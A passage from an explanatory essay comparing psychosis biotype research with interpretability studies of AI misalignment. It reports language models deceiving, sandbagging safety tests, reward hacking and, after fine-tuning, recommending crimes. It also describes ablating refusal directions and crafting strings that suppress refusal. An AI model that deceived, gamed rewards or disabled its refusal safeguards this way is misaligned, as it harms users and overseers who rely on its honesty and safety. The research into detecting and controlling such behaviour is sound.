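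| | Biotype 1 | Biotype 2 | Biotype 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 198 | 235 | 278 |
| General cognition | −2.58 | −1.94 | −0.35 |
| Antisaccade errors | 3.32 | 1.90 | 1.19 |
| P300 | −1.27 | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| Background brain activity | −0.55 | 0.68 | −0.05 |
| Diagnosis of schizophrenia | 59% | 46% | 32% |
| Diagnosis of bipolar disorder | 20% | 27% | 44% |

Patients in biotypes 1 and 2 have poor cognition, but those in biotype 1 have weak brain responses and low background activity, while those in biotype 2 have nearly normal responses and high background activity. Patients in biotype 3 are close to normal on most measures, despite having psychosis.

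A patient's diagnosis is a poor guide to their biotype. Of the patients with schizophrenia, 37% were in biotype 1, 35% in biotype 2 and 28% in biotype 3. Guessing biotype 3 for every patient would be right 39% of the time, and knowing the diagnosis would raise that only to 43%.

This mismatch does not show which system is better. The researchers reported that a statistical rule based on their measures identified the correct biotype for 91% of patients but the correct diagnosis for only 45%. The first figure was bound to be high because they had made the biotypes from those same measures.

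### Are there really three groups?

K-means always returns as many groups as the researcher asks for. If asked to divide people's heights into three groups, it would return a short, a medium and a tall group, even though heights follow a bell curve with no gaps. The tall group would average 1.2 standard deviations above the medium one. Parker and colleagues acknowledge this problem and responded by applying 24 methods of estimating the number of groups to an enlarged sample of 1,907 patients. The majority of the methods favoured three.

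That is a good argument against two groups or five, but a weaker one against a single continuous population. Most methods of this kind compare two groups with three or more, so they cannot show that there is only one. The main method in the 2016 study could, because it compared the real data with data in which the researchers had shuffled each score among patients. But shuffling also removes the correlations between scores. K-means can divide a long, narrow cloud of points more neatly than a round one, so correlated scores will seem to contain groups even if the cloud has no gaps. A fairer comparison would use simulated patients whose scores have the same correlations but form no groups.

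Clementz, Parker and colleagues (2021), in *Psychosis Biotypes*, repeated the procedure in a second sample of about 700 patients. According to the commentary, the average profiles of the three biotypes were nearly identical in the two samples (correlation 0.95). When the dividing lines from one sample were applied to the other, about 89% of patients stayed in the same biotype. The measures were also stable over a year, with reliabilities of 0.76 to 0.95, far higher than that of the P50 ratio alone.

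So the procedure gives repeatable results, which many endophenotype studies never achieved. But this doesn't show that the groups are distinct, since k-means would also divide two large samples of heights at nearly the same points, even though height varies continuously. A patient's biotype also depends on how researchers process the data. After they revised their methods for the 2021 paper, biotype 1 grew from 198 to 263 of the original 711 patients, so at least 65 people changed biotype without taking any new tests. Parker and colleagues later estimated that consistent assignment requires at least 1,100 patients, more than either sample had.

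The strongest evidence against a single scale of severity is that background brain activity is low in biotype 1 but high in biotype 2. If biotype 2 were just a milder form of biotype 1, its activity would be slightly low. The consortium found the same contrast in a test it had not used to define the biotypes, in which 437 participants listened to sounds repeating 40 times a second. The test was not a fully independent check, because it used the same kind of brain recording. The contrast supports the idea that patients differ in at least two ways, though both could vary continuously.

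The commentary argues that biotypes could still be useful. Kidney function and insulin resistance both vary continuously, but patients with poor kidney function and high insulin resistance often have the same underlying problem, kidney damage from diabetes. Grouping these patients together helps doctors, even though the group's boundaries are fuzzy and some members are ill for other reasons. The consortium has sometimes claimed no more than this. In *Challenges Facing the Identification of Neurobiologically Distinct Psychosis Subtypes*, a reply to the critic Neuhaus, it agreed that biology should eventually help define psychiatric diseases but called its own intentions "more modest".

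Nearly all the evidence on the biotypes comes from B-SNIP. The second sample was new, but the same consortium collected and analysed it. Other groups have had little chance to check the biotypes because the full set of tests takes a long time and needs specialized equipment. B-SNIP has tried to solve this with a short procedure that estimates a patient's biotype from an interview and a few cognitive tests. The procedure is quite accurate, with an area under the curve of about 0.95 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), so it should make independent studies easier. Its accuracy also suggests that cognition accounts for much of the difference between biotypes.

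### Medication, relatives and brain structure

Most of the patients had been ill and on medication for years, and both long illness and medication could change brain activity. The consortium responds that medication explained almost none of the variation in its measures, and that patients' relatives show similar patterns. In the 2016 data, relatives of patients in biotypes 1, 2 and 3 scored 0.86, 0.45 and 0.03 standard deviations below healthy people on cognition, and the patients' scores followed the same order. Parker and colleagues found similar patterns in 705 relatives without psychosis, few of whom would have been taking antipsychotics.

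This is a good reply to the objection about medication, but it does not show that the biotypes are separate conditions, because relatives will resemble patients on any measure that runs in families. If researchers divided patients by height, the relatives of the tall group would also be taller than average.

The relatives' results are less consistent for background activity. In 2016, relatives of patients in biotype 1 had slightly more of it than healthy people (0.08), although the patients themselves had much less. Parker and colleagues, using revised measures, did report a family resemblance. The inconsistency matters because B-SNIP expects these patients to respond to a particular drug on the basis of their low background activity.

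Brain scans offer a more independent test, because the researchers did not use them to make the biotypes. *Brain structure biomarkers in the psychosis biotypes* reports that the amount of grey matter separated the biotypes better than the diagnoses. The advantage was small in the 2016 data. The patients' average deficits across selected brain regions were 0.86, 0.71 and 0.46 standard deviations for the three biotypes, and 0.69, 0.67 and 0.34 for schizophrenia, schizoaffective disorder and bipolar disorder. The gap between the largest and smallest deficits was 0.40 for the biotypes and 0.35 for the diagnoses.

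*Supervised machine learning classification of psychosis biotypes based on brain structure* tested whether individual patients could be identified from brain scans, using 557 patients and 251 healthy people. Accuracy in telling each group from healthy people was 70%, 65% and 56% for the biotypes and 64%, 64% and 59% for the diagnoses, so the averages were almost the same. Only the program for biotype 1 was specific, meaning it did not also pick out patients from the other biotypes. But people whose scans looked more like biotype 1 tended to have had lower intellectual ability before any illness, whichever group they belonged to. The program may have detected a brain pattern related to general ability rather than to a distinct disease.

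### Genetic differences between the biotypes

Tamminga told Psychiatric News (2015) that she and her colleagues expected each biotype to have "a distinctive genetic profile" and to need its own drugs. If the biotypes were closer to the causes of psychosis than the diagnoses are, they should differ genetically at least as much as the diagnoses do.

The evidence so far gives this prediction little support. *Genetic Analysis of Psychosis Biotypes* compared ancestry-adjusted polygenic scores for schizophrenia and found that the biotypes share this risk. It also reported gene associations unique to individual biotypes, but the small samples make these hard to trust without replication. The scores do differ between diagnoses. In *Polygenic risk for schizophrenia and measured domains of cognition*, which also used B-SNIP data, patients with schizophrenia had the highest scores.

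The comparison somewhat favours diagnoses, because geneticists calculate the scores from studies of people diagnosed with schizophrenia. The biotypes also differ most in cognition, which the scores predict poorly. Patients in biotypes 1 and 3 are 2.2 standard deviations apart in general cognition. If the score explains 0.6% of the variation in cognition, as it did for reasoning in the UK Biobank, their average genetic scores should differ by only about 0.17 standard deviations. Researchers would need more than 500 patients in each biotype for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Biotypes could therefore have distinct genetic causes that these scores miss, but finding them would require a genome-wide study of the biotypes themselves, with far more patients than B-SNIP has tested.

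### The clozapine trial

Clozapine is the most effective antipsychotic, but doctors prescribe it sparingly because of its side effects. It increases some of the slow brain rhythms that are weak in biotype 1. The commentary reports that patients in biotype 1 taking clozapine had nearly normal background activity, while those taking it in the other biotypes were further from normal. Doctors had not assigned the drug at random, so other differences between the patients could explain this. If clozapine changes background activity, it could also change which biotype a patient falls into.

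A randomized trial is testing whether biotype predicts who benefits from clozapine. The trial's registration, UT Southwestern's *CLOZAPINE Response in Biotype-1*, states the hypothesis that patients in biotype 1 respond unusually well because of their low background activity. UT Southwestern plans to screen 524 people and enrol 320 from biotypes 1 and 2, who will receive either clozapine or risperidone, a more common antipsychotic. Neither patients nor staff will know who is taking which drug. The main outcome is the change in overall symptoms.

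The trial started in March 2022 at five sites, and UT Southwestern still listed it as recruiting in May 2026. If it runs for the planned 269 weeks, it will end around spring 2027.

Clozapine may work better than risperidone in both biotypes, so the trial would support the biotypes only if clozapine's advantage were larger in biotype 1 than in biotype 2. If the 320 patients divide into four equal groups, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting such a difference only if it is about 0.6 standard deviations. That is large for a psychiatric drug, so the trial could miss a smaller difference that would still matter to patients.

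## Are internal features of AI models simpler than misaligned behaviour?

Psychiatric geneticists hoped that laboratory measures would have simpler causes than diagnoses. Some researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) have a similar hope about language models, the systems behind chatbots. A model can misbehave in many ways, such as lying to users, flattering them or giving dangerous advice. If all of these depended on one measurable pattern inside the model, developers could watch for that pattern instead of testing for every kind of misbehaviour. AI researchers also have far better access to what they study than psychiatrists do, because they can record all the numbers inside a model, change some and run it again.

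### Activations, directions and features

A language model contains billions of weights, which are numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. When the model processes text, each layer uses the weights to produce a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word.

A list of 5,000 numbers describes a point in a space with 5,000 dimensions. A direction is a vector in that space along which some property of the model's behaviour varies. Researchers usually find one by subtracting averages:

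v = average activations for misaligned answers − average activations for aligned answers

After scaling v to a length of 1, they can test it in two ways. Steering adds some amount α of the direction to the activations x, and ablation removes whatever part of x lies along it:

steering: x + αv

ablation: x − (x · v)v

Researchers compare two directions by calculating the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In a space of about 5,000 dimensions, two random directions nearly always have a cosine within 0.03 of zero.

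A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called latents, and rebuilds each set of a model's activations from the few latents that are active. Researchers often treat the latents as the model's features. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, defines features as units that cannot be divided further, but latents may not meet that definition. Researchers choose the size of the dictionary, and one latent in a small dictionary may split into several narrower ones in a larger one. Counting latents therefore does not show how many parts a property has.

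### Emergent misalignment

Most of the evidence on whether misalignment has a simple internal form comes from emergent misalignment, the spread from a narrow lesson to broad misbehaviour, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned a finished model, or trained it a little further, on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. Nadaf reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. Others have since produced emergent misalignment by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations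 about extreme sports.

In an analogy with psychiatric genetics, training data and weights correspond to genes, internal features to endophenotypes, and misaligned behaviour to the disorder. Nobody appears to have published this comparison, and it is only an analogy. One difference is that geneticists wanted endophenotypes to help them find unknown genes, while AI developers already have the weights and usually the training data. Developers mainly want internal features for detecting and correcting misbehaviour.

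Many endophenotypes were also harder to measure reliably than the diagnosis, but with AI models the behaviour is harder to measure. A model's activations are the same every time it reads the same text, while measures of its behaviour are noisy because researchers usually ask another language model to grade the answers. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared 200 such grades with human ones and found a correlation of only 0.60. An internal feature could therefore be useful even if it were no simpler than the behaviour, as cotinine was for measuring smoking.

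"Simpler" could mean at least three things that researchers can measure:

- the property takes up few dimensions of the activation space
- a small change to the weights, or a small number of training examples, is enough to produce it
- a direction found with one dataset or model also works with others

A property can be simple in one of these senses but not in another, just as a trait can be influenced by fewer genetic variants than a disorder without being easier to study.

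### How small a change is enough

The most striking evidence for simplicity concerns the size of the change. Researchers often fine-tune a model by leaving its weights alone and adding a small adapter, whose size depends on its rank. A rank-1 adapter changes a table of weights W using only two lists of numbers, a and b:

new weights = W + s × b aᵀ

where s sets the strength. If W has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, it contains about 26 million weights, but the adapter has only 10,240 numbers. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Turner and colleagues found in 2025 that a single rank-1 adapter can make a model broadly misaligned. They also produced emergent misalignment in three families of models, Qwen, Llama and Gemma. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the rank-1 experiment in a Qwen model with 14 billion weights and found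 misalignment again.

This shows that a very small change can be enough to cause misalignment, but it is weaker evidence about how many dimensions misalignment needs. For any input x, a rank-1 adapter changes the output of its layer by s × b × (a · x), which always lies along b, so the experiment forces the misalignment to start from a single direction. Even when one small change is enough to produce a property, that property may usually have many causes. For example, one mutation in *KCNQ1* can give a person long QT syndrome, but many other things affect the QT interval in the general population.

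The number of training examples is even harder to interpret, because it depends on superficial features of the data. Rao and colleagues trained a model on bad financial advice and then on good advice. As few as 40 good examples seemed to undo the misalignment, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and most of this rapid recovery disappeared when the researchers matched the lengths. Li and colleagues rewrote training data in different formats while keeping the content the same. Examples written as code produced on average about half as much misalignment as examples written as questions and advice.

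Rao and colleagues also looked for a sudden turn in the adapter's direction during training, which Turner's group had reported as an internal sign of misalignment. They saw one in the first round of training on bad advice but not in later rounds, and such turns did not consistently match changes in behaviour.

### How many dimensions refusal takes up

The idea that a single direction in a model's activations could control a complex behaviour became prominent through research on refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi and colleagues studied how chatbots refuse harmful requests, as companies train them to do. They found the direction by subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from those for harmful ones. When they removed this direction, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests answered many of them.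 Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests.

But subtracting one average from another always gives one direction, however many dimensions the property has, just as k-means always returns the number of groups a researcher asks for. To find out whether refusal has more dimensions, researchers have to look for other directions that control it.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, did this with an automatic search. They looked for sets of perpendicular directions b₁, b₂ and so on for which every mixture

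r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + …, with no λ below zero

also controls refusal. Such mixtures form a cone. They found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, although in the larger cones more of the mixtures worked poorly.

Several dimensions could still belong to one mechanism. Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating one direction could weaken another even when the two were perpendicular, because later layers mix them. They therefore searched for directions that did not affect each other this way, and found several. In one small model, ablating four or more of these together disabled refusal more effectively than ablating the original direction. Because an automatic search could find directions that a model never uses in practice, the researchers also built strings of text that suppressed one of the independent directions. These strings got the model to answer harmful requests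 36% of the time, which suggests that ordinary input can affect at least that direction.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, incomplete questions and tasks a chatbot cannot do. The directions for different kinds of refusal typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. The researchers estimated each direction from only 32 prompts of each type, so sampling error probably made the directions look somewhat less alike than they are. Still, the directions for safety refusals grouped together, apart from those for incomplete or impossible requests.

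When Joad and colleagues steered with these directions, each one made the models refuse more harmful and harmless requests, in about the same proportions. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusals. Ablating the safety direction, however, nearly eliminated safety refusals, while the models still refused 30% to 50% of the incomplete or impossible requests. Similarly, some sparse autoencoder latents were common to many kinds of refusal, and others were specific to a few.

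Refusal therefore looks one-dimensional when researchers push a model towards it, but more complicated when they read it from the activations or try to remove it. Even five dimensions is very few out of several thousand. No psychiatric endophenotype has turned out to be nearly that simple genetically, although dimensions and genetic variants are too different for their numbers to be compared directly.

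### How many dimensions misalignment takes up

Refusal is a narrow behaviour that companies deliberately train into their models. Misalignment covers much more, and companies try to prevent it, so it might well be less simple.

Nadaf found evidence that it takes up few dimensions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 5,120 activations per word or part of a word in each layer. He had the model read the same answers twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Since the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected the kind of speaker the model represented. For each of four subjects, including medicine and computer code, Nadaf kept the four dimensions that captured most of this difference.

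The four sets overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would, but random sets of four dimensions out of 5,120 hardly overlap at all, so even a small overlap gives a large ratio. A more informative result is that a core of eight dimensions captured about 90% of each set, compared with about half if the sets had nothing in common.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing these dimensions from its activations throughout training. The rate of misaligned answers was 0.0%, compared with 27.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and 27.5% when he removed random dimensions. But the model also failed to learn the bad advice, so he may have removed its ability to represent any reckless speaker, which is broader than misalignment. Removing the dimensions after training eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. The rest may depend on other dimensions, or removing dimensions may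 work less well after training. These results come from one model.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that fine-tuning shifts a model's activations in similar ways for prompts from the training data and unrelated questions. This helps explain why narrow training can affect a model's behaviour more broadly, but the shared shift could still have many dimensions.

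To show that internal features are simpler than behaviour, researchers also need to know how many dimensions the behaviour has. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They expressed each change as a share of the largest increase possible:

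Δ = (rate after fine-tuning − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceives in 50% of its answers before fine-tuning and 75% afterwards, Δ is 0.5.

If misalignment were a single quantity, one overall score should predict all eight changes. The usual score, based on Betley's eight questions, correlated strongly with a model's average change (0.84) but left 40.5% of the variation in the eight behaviours unexplained. For example, fine-tuning on insecure code produced a score of zero in these models but increased discrimination by 0.18. Of the pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

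A single score for misalignment thus has some of the faults of a psychiatric diagnosis. But varied behaviour can have a simple cause. In Holzman's latent-trait model, one gene produced schizophrenia in some relatives and poor eye tracking in others. One internal direction could similarly lead to deception in one AI model and discrimination in another. Differences between the eight original models probably account for some of the unexplained variation. Chance differences between training runs may also contribute, because Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once.

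### Does one direction work across datasets?

If misalignment has one internal form, models that learned it from different datasets should share a direction for it. Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that they do. Their main result, as Li and colleagues describe it, was that directions from models with different training data mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8. Soligo's group also found that a direction from one model could suppress misalignment in another.

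*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) asked whether such models also share working parts. Haseeb and Tahir studied attention heads, the components that move information from one word to another. They fine-tuned three copies of a small Qwen model on bad medical, financial and sports advice, then ranked 368 heads in each by how far they moved the activations in the misaligned direction. Three heads were among the top five in all three models. If the top five had been random, the chance of at least one head appearing in all three lists would have been about one in a thousand.

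The table shows the effect of replacing the outputs of each model's top five heads with those from the same heads in the original model.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Five heads therefore account for much of the misalignment, though less in the medical model. The test used only nine questions, and all three models started from the same original model.

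They had also all learned from bad advice, which matters because Li and colleagues found that directions often do not transfer between kinds of data. The team extracted directions from models trained on advice, on unpopular tastes in art and music, and on code. Some of the code datasets had the same content as the others in a different format.

| Datasets compared | Model | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
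| Medical and financial advice | Olmo | 0.77 |
| Medical advice and unpopular tastes | Qwen | 0.80 |
| Medical advice and the same advice as code | Qwen | 0.46 |
| Financial advice and insecure code | Olmo | 0.18 |
| Medical advice and insecure code | Olmo | −0.04 |
| Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | Qwen | −0.12 |

The cosine between two directions is much like the genetic correlation between a trait and a disorder. Its square is the share of one direction's squared length that lies along the other. That share is 59% for medical and financial advice, and almost zero for medical advice and insecure code.

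Li and colleagues also tested ablation on a model trained on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing the model's own direction reduced this to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. This is only one pair of models, but using the wrong direction as a safety measure would have made the model more misaligned. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) also found that directions from different datasets had less in common than Soligo's group had reported, and concluded that no single "evilness" direction exists across its datasets.

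A direction for a related property may not be enough to correct misalignment either. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning on risky financial data raised a large Llama model's rate of misaligned answers from 0.0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering with an honesty direction from the original model then raised the honesty score to 74.6% or 79.4%, depending on the method, well above its level before fine-tuning. But 20.8% or 24.2% of answers were still misaligned, so dishonesty and misalignment overlap in this model but are not the same dimension.

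The two sets of results are compatible. Soligo's finding seems to hold across datasets that look alike, such as those made of questions and advice, but not when the format changes. If so, misalignment has more than one internal form, but fewer forms than there are datasets.

### The selection problem

Nearly all this evidence comes from models that researchers made misaligned on purpose, using thousands of examples that all teach the same kind of lesson. These models may resemble families with long QT syndrome, in which a single cause has a large effect. Misalignment that arises by accident in ordinary training may instead have many small causes, as schizophrenia does. If so, researchers who studied only the deliberate cases would underestimate its complexity.

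The choice of models adds to the problem, because researchers who need a misaligned model will pick one in which the method works. Much of the work on internal features uses Qwen2.5 models, which are easy to make misaligned, but Domingues and colleagues found that models vary greatly in how susceptible they are. Averaged over the eight behaviours and 13 datasets, Δ was 0.565 for the most susceptible model and 0.001 for the least, a newer Qwen model. That low figure may reflect the newer model's unusual design, which prevented the adapter from modifying much of it.

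Many small causes would not necessarily make the internal feature complicated, however. Suppose that ordinary training contains m separate faults, that each shifts the activations by the same small amount, and that any two of these shifts have a cosine of ρ. If two copies of a model learn from different sets of m faults and the shifts simply add up, the cosine between their total shifts is

mρ / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

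This formula also gives the reliability of an average of several brain scans. With ρ = 0.1, two single faults have almost nothing in common, but the cosine is 0.53 for sets of ten faults and 0.92 for sets of 100, because the small part that the faults share adds up while the rest mostly cancels out. If ρ is zero, the total shifts stay perpendicular however many faults there are, and each copy goes wrong in its own direction. How much the faults have in common therefore matters more than how many there are. Li and colleagues' results suggest that faults share a great deal when their formats are similar and may share nothing when their formats differ.

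Nadaf came a little closer to ordinary training by mixing bad data from four subjects while keeping the total amount the same. After training on this mixture, 26.9% of answers were misaligned, compared with 1.0% for a similar mixture of harmless data and an average of 15.4% for the four subjects separately. The difference between the mixture and the single subjects could be due to chance (P = 0.15), but spreading the bad data across subjects clearly did not weaken its effect much. Four subjects are still very few, and all the data was deliberately bad.

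*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, November 2025) provides the nearest evidence from realistic training. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model tries a task and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. Reward hacking means earning the score without doing the task properly, for instance by making a program pass its tests without fixing the bug. The paper found that this can also lead to broad misalignment. Here the training process rewards the bad behaviour, whereas in the other experiments researchers write it into the data. But reward hacking is one kind of fault that training rewards repeatedly, so it may be another large cause. Li and colleagues tested only fine-tuning on fixed examples and left reinforcement learning for future work.

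Researchers could settle whether misalignment has one internal form or many by comparing copies of one model that became misaligned in different ways, including some that nobody meant to misalign. They would extract a direction from each copy and ablate it in all the others, as Li and colleagues did with one pair. If misalignment has one form, a direction from a copy trained on bad advice should reduce misbehaviour in a reward-hacking copy about as much as that copy's own direction does. If it has many, each direction will reduce misbehaviour only in the copy it came from.

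Researchers could use the same copies to compare activations with behaviour directly. Domingues and colleagues already estimate how many independent dimensions their eight behaviours contain. Researchers could do the same for the shifts in activations and see which number is smaller, much as Matoba and colleagues used one method for both brain measures and disorders. This would require many copies, because 13 copies can reveal at most 13 dimensions.

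Accidental misalignment will be hard to study this way because it may be rare. Haseeb and Tahir used 50 misaligned answers to estimate each direction. If a model misbehaves in one answer in 1,000, researchers would need about 50,000 answers to find 50 misaligned ones. And if the grading model wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000, about half of the answers it flags will be false alarms, which would distort the direction.

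## Does an internal marker in an AI model cause the misalignment it detects?

An internal marker is a measurable pattern in a model's activations that is associated with misaligned behaviour. Kendler and Neale's question about endophenotypes, whether they are part of the cause of a problem or only a sign of it, also applies to these markers. If a marker is only a sign, developers can use it to detect misalignment, but removing it will not improve the model's behaviour. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) draw a similar distinction in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, where they write that an internal feature for deception could be causally important or a "side product".

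Everything a language model writes depends on its activations, so some pattern in them must lead to the misbehaviour. It is harder to show that a particular marker is part of that pattern. Psychiatrists could rarely change an endophenotype to test whether it caused the disorder, but AI researchers can change a marker directly by steering or ablation.

### Probes for deception

A linear probe is a simple classifier that turns a set of activations x into a score:

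score = w · x + b

Researchers choose the weights w and the constant b so that the scores separate two sets of examples as well as possible. A high score shows that the activations are associated with a property, but it doesn't show that the model uses them to produce the behaviour.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a deception probe that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built in 2025. They gave a model simple factual statements, each after an instruction to pretend to be either honest or deceptive. The statements were the same under both instructions, and the researchers ignored the last five words or parts of words in each, so the probe had to learn from the effect of the instruction.

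They then tested the probe on more realistic deception. In one test, the model plays a trading bot that receives an inside tip, and its boss later asks whether it traded on inside information. In another, the model deliberately does badly on a safety test. The probe would score a randomly chosen deceptive answer higher than a randomly chosen honest one more than 96% of the time (an AUROC above 0.96). But it sometimes gave high scores to completely honest answers.

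Natarajan and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and tested it on ten datasets. The AUROC ranged from 0.374 to 0.984 and averaged 0.689. The probe did worst when a role put the model under pressure to deny facts it had learned. When the model played a Boeing spokesperson, for example, the probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive. It also flagged harmless fiction. Probes trained on each dataset's own examples reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations contained the information needed to detect deception, but the original probe was also measuring something else.

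The probe may have been measuring whether the model obeyed instructions. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, rebuilt it for Llama 3.3 70B and tested it on sums where the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. The probe rated the correct answer as more honest only 17% of the time. They then trained a new probe with examples in which obeying an instruction meant answering falsely, and it had a perfect AUROC on this test. They had designed the new probe to pass the test, but it also separated true from false answers well (AUROC 0.976) in conversations where the model played characters such as a flat-earther.

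*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) reports that probes that were nearly perfect on clean data similarly failed when the writing style changed. Training on varied styles restored an average AUROC of about 0.98, even on new styles. Researchers can therefore correct for a misleading feature once they know about it, but there may be others they have not thought of.

A high AUROC can also hide poor performance at the strict thresholds that developers need. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, trained a probe on similar pairs of instructions. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of honest answers, the probe detected 32% of lies, and the best of their other detectors detected 47%. If one answer in 1,000 is a lie, the probe will raise about 30 false alarms for every lie it detects.

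*AgentDecept* (2026) found a marker that could not have caused the misalignment it detected. The study had GLM-4.7-Flash process records of tasks that Google's Gemini had carried out, and applied a probe to GLM's activations. The probe detected Gemini's falsifications with an AUROC of 0.979, although nothing inside GLM could have affected what Gemini had already done. But it caught only 18.9% of the falsified records at a 1% false-alarm rate. If the scores for honest and falsified records had followed bell curves of equal width, it would have caught about 70%, so a few honest records probably had very high scores.

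### Labels for deception

These results also depend on whether researchers can tell which answers are deceptive. Smith and colleagues argue that they often cannot, for three reasons.

Some deceptive behaviour is more like a reflex than a strategy. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators without planning to, and a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may do the same. A probe that detects such reflexes may fail on a model that plans to mislead its developers.

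A model may also be playing a character. Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to act as a secret service agent who guards a secure facility and is hiding a possible security breach. The model denied the breach, but it also described the agent's posture and voice, as if writing a story. A common honesty test would count the denial as dishonest.

Finally, a prompt can change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Gemini may have believed this false claim, in which case it wasn't lying.

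Looking for lies instead of strategic deception is a partial solution. Al Zami and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says when it has no reason to lie. This is easier to check, but it does not settle how to treat role-play. Von Klinski and colleagues count a flat-earther character's claims as lies because the ordinary assistant would reject them. If role-play did not count as lying, some of the failures they report would not be failures.

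In a careful study, psychiatrists could agree on who had a diagnosis of schizophrenia, even though they doubted that it was one disease. Deception researchers, by contrast, may disagree about whether an answer is deceptive, and a better probe cannot resolve that disagreement.

### Persona features and persona vectors

Emergent misalignment is easier to recognize, because the models openly recommend crimes or praise dictators. It is also where researchers have best combined detection with intervention. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, studied copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents and proceeded in three steps:

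1. They found the 1,000 latents whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning.
2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these latents.
3. They kept the ten that produced the most misalignment.

Wang and colleagues called the strongest latent the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. The effect on the fine-tuned copies is the better evidence, because they had chosen the latents mainly for their effect on the original model.

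Strong steering made the answers incoherent, so the researchers used the strongest setting at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. Even at that setting, the misaligned answers sounded like a comically evil character.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four other models. Steering with a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time and brought misaligned models back to near their original rates. The features were most active on web pages about villains and domination. This supports Wang and colleagues' explanation that models learn many characters from ordinary text and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the malicious ones.

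Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) started from a description of a trait rather than from a misaligned model. They calculated a "persona vector" for the trait by comparing answers that show it with answers that do not (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). They identified vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination (*Where is the Mind?*, 2026). Adding a vector induced the behaviour, and subtracting it suppressed the behaviour.

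Persona vectors also have side effects. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that steering with an "evil" vector reliably changed the character of the text, but that its fluency and coherence varied. In one example, given a prompt about a man called Alex who wanted revenge, the steered model described him as a psychopath who enjoyed torture. This dark fiction does not show that the model itself would harm anyone.

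### Good detectors that may not control behaviour

Al Zami and colleagues compared detection and steering in the same model, Llama 3.3 70B, using two directions in its activations. The first was the difference between the model's average activations when it played dishonest characters and when it played honest ones. The second was the direction of their deception probe. The two were about equally good at detecting a separate set of lies, with AUROCs of 0.977 and 0.971.

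The researchers then steered the model in 27 scenarios that gave it a fact to hide. They scored each answer from 0, for hiding the fact, to 1, for revealing it. The persona direction lowered the average score from 0.48 to 0.20. The probe's direction lowered it by 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.22 to a rise of 0.04. The test was too small to show that the two directions differ in their effects, but it shows that good detection does not guarantee a clear effect on behaviour.

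A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose that one activation, x₁, rises with both lying and formal language, while another, x₂, rises only with formal language:

x₁ = lying + formality

x₂ = formality

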